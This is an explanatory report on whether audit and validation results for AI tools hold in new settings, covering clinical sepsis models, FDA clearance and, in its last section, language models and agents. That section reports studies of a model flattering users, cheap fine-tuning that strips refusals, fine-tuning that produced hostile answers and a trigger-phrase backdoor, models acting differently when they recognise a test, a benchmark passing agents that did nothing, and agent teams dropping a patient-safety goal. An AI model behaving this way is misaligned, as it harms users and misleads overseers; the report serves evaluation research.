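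These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but both often change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) says that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. If sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 95% in the example, the positive predictive value in the general population would rise from 16% to about 25%, but the test would miss four of the 20 ill people instead of two.

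An auditor also needs to know which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose an auditor mistakes the move from clinic to general population for a shift in inputs alone and reweights the clinic's results by how common positive and negative results are in the general population. At the clinic, 31% of positive results and 2.7% of negative ones were wrong. Reweighting gives an error rate of about 6% for the general population, but the true rate is still 10%. The method fails because it assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, when the chance that a positive result is correct has changed.

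*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents a method that corrects for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. It warns that users who do not know what caused a shift should not apply the method without further investigation. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* recommends recomputing predictive values after a prevalence shift, reweighting the results for subgroups after a shift in inputs, and reporting both the raw and adjusted figures with the assumptions.

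Neither adjustment helps if the relation between input and outcome has changed in some unknown way. For example, if applicants start reciting answers that a chatbot wrote, a transcript that once indicated a capable nurse may no longer do so, because a less capable applicant could rehearse the same answers. Only new cases with known outcomes can show how well the scores still predict those outcomes.

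### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an auditor tests a system on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 passes would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n cases without an event.

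The limit applies only to failures that the auditor would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before being reassured that it found none. If nobody compared transcripts with recordings, 3,000 interviews could have no known transcription errors even if errors were common.

The limit also applies to the average across all 3,000 cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups. If a group contributes 1% of the cases, it accounts for only 30 of the passes, and its limit is 10%.

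If 5% of later use is of a kind the auditor never sampled, such as interviews in Spanish, the system could fail on all of it. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, even if nothing has changed in the other 95% of cases. More tests in English would hardly help, because even after three million passes the worst case would still be about 5%.

Sixty interviews in Spanish without a failure would help far more, putting the limit for Spanish at 5% and bringing the overall worst case down to about 0.35%. However, the auditor could claim only about 90% confidence that both limits hold at once. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend some on unusual cases, even though a purely random sample gives a cleaner estimate of the average.

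The 5.1% figure is a limit rather than a forecast. Software that transcribes English well may also transcribe Spanish well, but results from 3,000 English interviews aren't enough to estimate how likely that is. Such an estimate also requires knowing how the software works or what data it was trained on.

### Reasons to expect the same mechanism

Medicine has long faced this question with randomised trials. *Randomised trials in context* summarises the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that a successful trial is good evidence that a treatment helped some of the people in it, but that more evidence is needed to claim it will help people elsewhere. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, adds that judging whether a trial applies to other patients takes clinical rather than statistical expertise. Judging whether a hiring tool's audit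 applies to nursing applicants probably takes similar expertise, from someone who knows how nurses talk about their work.

The further evidence is hard to get without making the original study pointless. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. To know that a result from rats applies to humans, researchers need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if they knew enough about humans to be sure of that, they would not need to study rats.

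Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process at which important differences are likely to appear. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody can ethically run the experiment on people. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to humans. Comparing a late stage helps because earlier differences should leave traces there.

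The recruiter's hospital could run a similar check by having its staff transcribe 50 recordings by hand and comparing the results with the software's transcripts. It wouldn't need to know each nurse's "correct" score. AI Interviewer's scoring model reads only the transcript, so a candidate's accent, microphone or background noise can affect the score only by changing the transcript. If the software transcribed the recordings about as accurately as it had transcribed other speakers in an audit, none of those differences would matter much. Nurses who trained abroad may also phrase their answers differently, but the check wouldn't show how that affects their scores, because even a perfect transcript would pass the difference on to the scoring model.

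Tracing a process is harder inside a machine-learning model, which may rely on cues that nobody intended it to use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) mentions pneumonia detectors that could exploit information specific to one hospital. Testing for such cues helps, but only with the ones somebody thinks of.

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that Steel's circle is a matter of degree. An extrapolation succeeds if it reaches the kind of conclusion people wanted, the conclusion is justified and accurate, and the original study still contributes to it. The more local evidence people gather, the less the original study contributes. A hospital is unlikely to consider this a failure, since evidence about its own applicants is better than an audit of someone else's. But if 500 hospitals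 each have to run a full test, a shared audit saves them little. Modest conclusions need less local evidence to carry over. Fifty transcripts might show that the software broadly handles Filipino accents, but not that the hospital's impact ratio will be 0.99.

### New users

A system can also fail at the same task because different people are using it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. Some users left out important information, the models misinterpreted other users, and users did not consistently follow good recommendations. An audit that gave the models complete case descriptions would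 not have found these problems.

Changing the outcome measured can also reverse a finding. In another experiment that Mukundan and colleagues discuss, nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with the ordinary version did better than the control group during practice, but worse once they had to work without it. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this problem. An auditor who measured only the practice sessions would have concluded that the ordinary version helped students.

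Conversation makes reweighting especially difficult. A user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so the model partly determines its own inputs, and q(x) depends on the model as well as the setting. Mukundan and colleagues add that future conversations may not follow the probability distribution assumed for them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) considers another problem, human raters who drop out of an evaluation. If people with weaker English are more likely to drop out and rate the outputs differently, the remaining ratings misrepresent the people who will use the system.

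Using a system may even change the relation that the audit measured. Steel's example is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Almost everyone gained at first, but then landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire field workers, and the wages of the land-poor suffered. Even a forecast based on an accurate description of the village before the project would have got this wrong. Hiring software could plausibly have a similar effect once applicants know what it rewards.

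Evidence about a system and evidence about its users may each be sound without supporting a conclusion about the two together. Reynolds calls this a failure of composition. One study might show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most errors in memos from a different product. These studies do not show that the lawyers would catch the model's errors. Reynolds wants evaluators to check that one study ends where the next begins, by comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Companies skipped this step when they advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the basis of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

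### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each claim behind a consequential decision. The institution has to state each claim and explain whether the data measure what the claim is about, what could undermine it, and why the evidence applies to the people and workflow involved. It also has to state how much reliance the evidence justifies, who answers challenges, and which changes require a new assessment. The provider supplies evidence about what the system can do and its known limits, and the deployer justifies the local use. A designated assessor then judges whether the evidence supports that use.

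The assessor can reach four findings, and each leads to a different response. The examples here apply them to AI Interviewer.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "A low score shows a poor attitude" |
| The claim makes sense but lacks evidence | Gather evidence, narrow the use or hold off | "The tool scores nurses with strong accents fairly" |
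| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | "Men and women score alike in screening interviews with default criteria" |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | Staff find garbled transcripts |

Mukundan and colleagues consider a hypothetical employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. Managers also describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The model has performed well, but only on people the employer hired under its old process. This is a problem of overlap, because the employer never observed how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Under their proposal, the employer would have to stop claiming that low scores indicate poor diligence and hold off on automatic rejection until it had evidence about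 all applicants and about the policy's effects.

The Validity Case's best feature is that it ends in a permitted use rather than a pass or a fail. In the 3,000-test example, an assessor could permit interviews in English and exclude those in Spanish. If the exclusion works, the worst case would drop from 5.1% back to about 0.1% without any new tests. Mukundan and colleagues recognise that a limit recorded only in technical documentation may change little, so they want restrictions built into interfaces and staff procedures.

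Some limits are harder to enforce. A hospital can switch off Spanish interviews, but it would struggle to keep accented speech out of the interviews the tool scores. Sending only accented candidates to a human interviewer would treat them differently, which might create a new fairness problem. Having people score every interview would avoid that but would give up most of the tool's benefit. Gathering the missing evidence looks like the better response for the recruiter.

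The proposal is much less specific about how to reach a finding. It sets no general accuracy threshold, which seems right, because a missed cancer and a clumsy summary call for different standards. But two competent assessors could read the same file and permit different uses. Mukundan and colleagues list consistency among the questions that still need testing, and they concede that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. They also recognize that a provider's evidence may not match a deployer's workflow, but they give no procedure for comparing the two. Reynolds's comparison of object, population, conditions, outcome and period would provide one with little extra work.

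Deployers may also lack the means or the motive to do the work. A small hospital may have no statistician, and the department that wants the tool may also write the case for it. Mukundan and colleagues would require independent assessment where the consequences are severe or where incentives threaten the review's credibility, which would cover many uses in hiring and medicine. Both a rule to suspend the tool when an assumption fails and the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose work only if someone notices the failure.

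## What happened when hospitals used tested tools on new patients?

Hospitals are better placed than most buyers to notice when a tool fails, because their records show which patients later turned out to be ill. Researchers have used these records to check AI tools already in use on the wards, and one of those checked most often is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

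### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built and tested the model on data from about 405,000 hospital visits or stays at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

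Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible alert thresholds, not how many alerts are correct.

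In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

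Epic objected in a statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC.

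Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same group, about 7% of the sepsis cases, as evidence that the model added little. Catching them would have taken about 6,900 alerts, or 38 per patient caught. Some doctors might accept that for a disease this deadly, but staff who get so many alerts may stop reading them.

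### A dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic calculated its figures itself, without an outside audit, but an auditor might well have confirmed them. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

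Epic had therefore measured how well the model identifies patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis, but hospitals want a warning before treatment starts. The first version even used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate when it made predictions after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, too late for the warning to be of much use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for this version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

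The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore has at least two possible causes, new patients and a new definition of sepsis, and the published figures don't separate them. Changing the definition alone can shift the AUC considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.85 by the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 by Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 0.94 by a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. That range of 0.09 compares with a gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Michigan's result and Epic's.

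### One model in nine hospitals

A study tested the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

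About 12% of encounters involved sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs (0.54 and 0.56), compared with between 4% and 5% at the two with the highest AUCs. The pattern is rough, since one hospital with an 8.2% sepsis rate had an AUC of 0.70, while another with a 6.5% rate had an AUC of 0.60.

A higher rate of sepsis changes the share of alerts that are correct but does not by itself change the AUC. The researchers suggest instead that sepsis is harder to recognise in very sick patients. Someone on chemotherapy may have a racing pulse and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis, so the model has trouble ranking that patient below one who has it. Nine hospitals are too few to show how much of the difference is due to cancer and how much to other illnesses. A cancer centre would still have good reason to doubt an average figure from general hospitals. If it had Epic's results for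 cancer patients alone, it could reweight them to get a better estimate.

### Epic's other tools

The sepsis model performed unusually badly, but Epic's other tools also tended to fall short of the company's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table gives the AUCs for the five tools with more than one study.

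| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

On average, the deterioration tool matched Epic's figure almost exactly, but a hospital that relied on this average could have badly misjudged how well the tool worked for its own patients. For all five tools, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Some of the lowest results come from special groups. The 0.63 for deterioration comes from 500 patients with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 patients taking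 antibiotics at home after leaving hospital. But the deterioration tool's AUC also varied among surgical patients at seven Yale New Haven hospitals, from 0.72 to 0.85.

The true averages may be even lower, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. But Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies examined its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

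### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic described to Becker's Hospital Review as the current international consensus (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Epic also replaced the old statistical formula with a more flexible type of model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. This time the results were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model, run in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site,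 with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

Local training may not account for the improvement, because Epic also changed the definition and the type of model. All four systems had trained their copies before the study began, so Wong and colleagues cannot say how the new model performs without local training, and the study offers little evidence for hospitals that install it that way.

The high AUCs are also partly due to easy cases. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis raises a model's AUC, even though doctors don't need help telling the two apart. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Easy cases may help explain why the model did best at MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours,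 and worst at Michigan, where it lasted about 22 hours.

The alerts still burdened staff. When Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Staff had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours.

Two hospitals can need quite different settings for the same model, even if they rely on the same validation study. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's.

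The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may well recognise many of these cases without help, because the patients are already very ill when they arrive. But a hospital with a slow laboratory will get less from the model than its AUC suggests.

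### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system from Duke University in North Carolina, appears to have transferred well. It updates a patient's risk score every hour, using both fixed facts about the patient and changing ones, such as vital signs and medication. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, first validated the model at Duke, including on patients from a later period. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's account of putting the system into use, cautions that lessons from a single centre may not apply elsewhere.

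In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system. The test covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research, reports that the model performed strongly and that such results remain uncommon.

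Community hospitals differ from a university hospital in their patients, staff and equipment, so this was a serious test. However, Summa used Sepsis Watch in emergency departments, as Duke had, and sepsis seems to be easier to predict there. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well Epic's second version predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Summa result is good evidence for using Sepsis Watch in other emergency departments, but much weaker evidence for using it on wards.

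The evidence also covers only the model, not the whole service. At Duke, a team from several professions designed a workflow around the alerts. A hospital that copies the software without the workflow may get equally accurate scores and still not treat patients sooner.

### What FDA clearance certifies

Hospitals can also look to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates many medical AI tools as medical devices, especially those that read scans. The FDA mostly reviews evidence from the manufacturer and does not test the device itself. It authorises each device for an intended use (its stated purpose) and for particular indications (the condition and the patients). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and that most AI systems fall into the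 middle one.

Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. A manufacturer with a novel product can use the De Novo route, but must show that the product is safe and effective in its own right. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, criticise the 510(k) route because it lets gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next. A device may be cleared because it resembles a second, which was cleared because it resembles a third that nobody tested thoroughly on patients.

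The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 of them to registered trials. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or readmission. The search may have missed some studies, and the FDA monitors devices in ways the public cannot see. But a hospital that takes FDA clearance to mean that a device has been shown to help patients is nearly always going beyond the published evidence.

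Clearance doesn't show whether a device suits a particular hospital. Winkler and colleagues imagine a system that predicts infections after knee replacement. Its makers train it on young, fairly healthy patients at a private clinic, and a public hospital with much sicker patients then adopts it. The public hospital could use the system exactly as intended, for the same purpose and the same operation, and still get poor predictions.

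### Off-label use and planned changes

US doctors may also use a legally marketed device outside its indications, called off-label use, although the manufacturer may not promote it for that use. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program to flag strokes on brain scans of adults, and a doctor runs it on a child's scan. The doctor may have a good reason, such as the lack of a comparable tool for children, but the FDA's review provides no direct evidence that the result is right. The program may display the result just as it would for an adult. The doctor needs other evidence, such as a study in children or the hospital's own tests.

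Using a device only within its indications is safer, but it may still not have been tested on similar patients. Of the 12 heart-device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 42% excluded pregnant women. If a heart device is indicated for "adults", using it on a pregnant woman is not off-label, even if its trial excluded pregnant women.

Clearance also applies to a particular version of a model. In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026) remind heart specialists that regulators review a static model for a specific use, and that clinicians remain responsible for using it appropriately. A manufacturer that changes its model significantly would normally have to go back to the FDA.

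Since 2022, US law has offered manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke program for new scanners and release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, which would suit a model that each hospital trains on its own patients' data.

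These plans partly answer a question Brundage and colleagues left open: which changes are material enough to require a new review. The manufacturer and the FDA decide this in advance for the changes they can foresee. But like automatic lapse, the plans are poorly suited to changes in a device's surroundings, such as a hospital opening a cancer ward.

### What local validation takes

The most direct remedy is local validation, in which a hospital tests the tool on its own patients. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run a tool silently before using it, with its scores hidden from clinicians. They also advise hospitals to budget for a full validation study and for monitoring afterwards.

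Mass General Brigham's study shows how much work this can involve. Staff there matched each of the model's inputs to an item in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model silently scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The team wrote database queries to identify sepsis under each of the three definitions, checked them against 35 patient records, and compared the model's scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters. The test ended 15 months after the last training data.

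The main drawbacks of a silent test are probably staff time and delay. A database query can label thousands of cases with little staff time, but Wong and colleagues note that such labels agree only imperfectly with doctors' review of the records, which is the standard. If a doctor needs 15 minutes per record, reviewing 400 takes 100 hours. And if the tool works, patients go without its help during the test.

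When hospitals skip the silent phase, a model's alerts can affect the records used to test it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection once doctors have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both as a precaution. If the patient also has organ trouble from another cause, the patient will then count as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since the model was live during their study. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

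A silent test avoids this problem but can't show whether clinicians will act on the alerts or patients will benefit. Hospitals that can afford both should probably start with a silent test of accuracy, then run a limited launch that measures how quickly patients get treatment.

### Which hospitals can do it

The hospitals that have published these studies are mostly large or belong to universities. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Smaller hospitals also see too few patients, a problem that money alone cannot solve. Epic recommends training the second version of its sepsis tool on at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham's study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost three years to reach 35,000, and by then the oldest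 records might no longer reflect how the hospital works.

Testing is also hard at that size. The two hospitals had 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, or about 50 each. If the model caught 30 out of 50, the hospital would estimate that it catches 60% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. That is precise enough to detect a failure as severe as the first version's at Michigan, where it caught 33% of cases, but not to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

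The nine-hospital study suggests that sepsis models work best in hospitals with less severely ill patients, which are often small. A small hospital may therefore have a tool that works well but no way to confirm it. Belonging to a larger network helps, as it did for Mass General Brigham's two small hospitals, although a problem at one site can be missed when results are reported for the whole network.

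Independent hospitals could evaluate a tool together without sharing patient records. In Wong's study, four health systems each ran the same analysis on their own patients and pooled only the results. A group of similar rural hospitals could do the same if Epic or a university supplied the code, though each hospital would still need someone who understands its data.

A hospital that can't do even that could still set its own threshold. It could take 100 past sepsis cases, find the score that 60 of them reached before onset, and count how many alerts that threshold would have produced among all its patients. This would show whether staff could handle the alerts before they had to respond to any, but it would not improve the model.

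## Do language models and agents behave in use as they did under audit?

A general-purpose language model has no fixed purpose, so an auditor can't list its uses and test each one. People can type anything into it, and most long conversations are new. By contrast, a hospital that sets its own threshold for a sepsis model still knows what the model is for, which data it uses and what a correct prediction looks like. Eightfold avoids some of this problem by giving a language model one job with default criteria, but a company that offers its staff a similar model in a chat window sets no such limits.

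The system also changes often, sometimes overnight. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with several OpenAI models. The rates often varied more while a model was in service than when OpenAI replaced it with the next one. Some of this variation may come from edits to the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation. An auditor who waited for a new version number would miss these edits.

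A model can behave differently in use than it did under audit for at least four reasons: its configuration may be different, a customer may have retrained it, it may be working alongside other models, or it may have changed its behaviour during the audit because it recognised a test.

### Tools, languages and a scoring fault

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to look up and change a customer's order. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) examined τ-bench, a widely used test of such agents. In the test, a second language model plays the customer, the agent follows a written policy and edits a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

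Chen ran one agent on 30 retail tasks and translated three documents it reads from English into Chinese, first one at a time and then all together. The documents were the policy, the tool descriptions, and the error messages the tools return. Translating only the tool descriptions raised the agent's success rate by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 14.2. Translating all three documents raised it by 5.6 points. The English runs came from a separate batch, so something other than language may explain part of the difference. Still, if a Chinese retailer translated the tool descriptions, its agent could well perform noticeably differently from the one an auditor had tested in English, even with the same model.

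An auditor can't apply a standard correction for language. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, the share of runs in which the agent broke down rose from 6.5% to 13.2% on the retail tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% on a set of airline tasks.

Chen also found that a score can be wrong even under the test's own conditions. τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct result by carrying out the right actions in the same database that the agent used, and does not undo them. Chen's own test software scored each run after it had ended, so it graded the result of those actions instead of the agent's work. An agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. When Chen replayed the recorded actions of four agents on a clean database, their overall success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent in first place dropped to third.

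τ-bench's own software reads the score earlier and avoids this fault. But a buyer who saw 94% in a report and 65% in use would probably blame the new setting, when the agent had never done any better. Before asking whether a result carries over, a deployer therefore needs some assurance that the result was right. Running the auditor's tests in the deployer's own configuration would help with both questions, if the auditor recorded enough detail to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues found that public test results rarely include it.

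### Fine-tuned copies

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer then uses a copy that no auditor has examined. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20. The copy complied with many harmful requests that the original refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

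Fine-tuning a model after its audit can change its behavior in areas unrelated to the new training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of replies containing insecure code, none of which disclosed the flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In one variation, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. An auditor who repeated the original tests on that version would have found nothing wrong unless they happened to use the phrase.

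Most customers don't train on insecure code, and a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own letters probably faces a much milder effect. But Qi's result with ordinary data shows that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it. The firm can check for this by rerunning the safety tests on the fine-tuned copy, which takes little work if the auditor has published them. A pass would show that the tested safeguards survived, but not that the training had no other effects.

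### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides from a patient's record whether to treat for sepsis.

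The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams of agents gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap,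 at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability or from its gap on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the program.

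The study probably overstates how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. Srinivasan and colleagues chose two programming tasks on which earlier researchers had found a gap, and built a conflict between safety and cost into each. On a third type of task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. The study tested only Anthropic's models.

### One agent for each user

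In those teams, all the agents shared the same goals, but agents that work for different people may compete for the same resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios of this kind and compared one agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table shows the results for two Anthropic models when the agents in a team could message each other.

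| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
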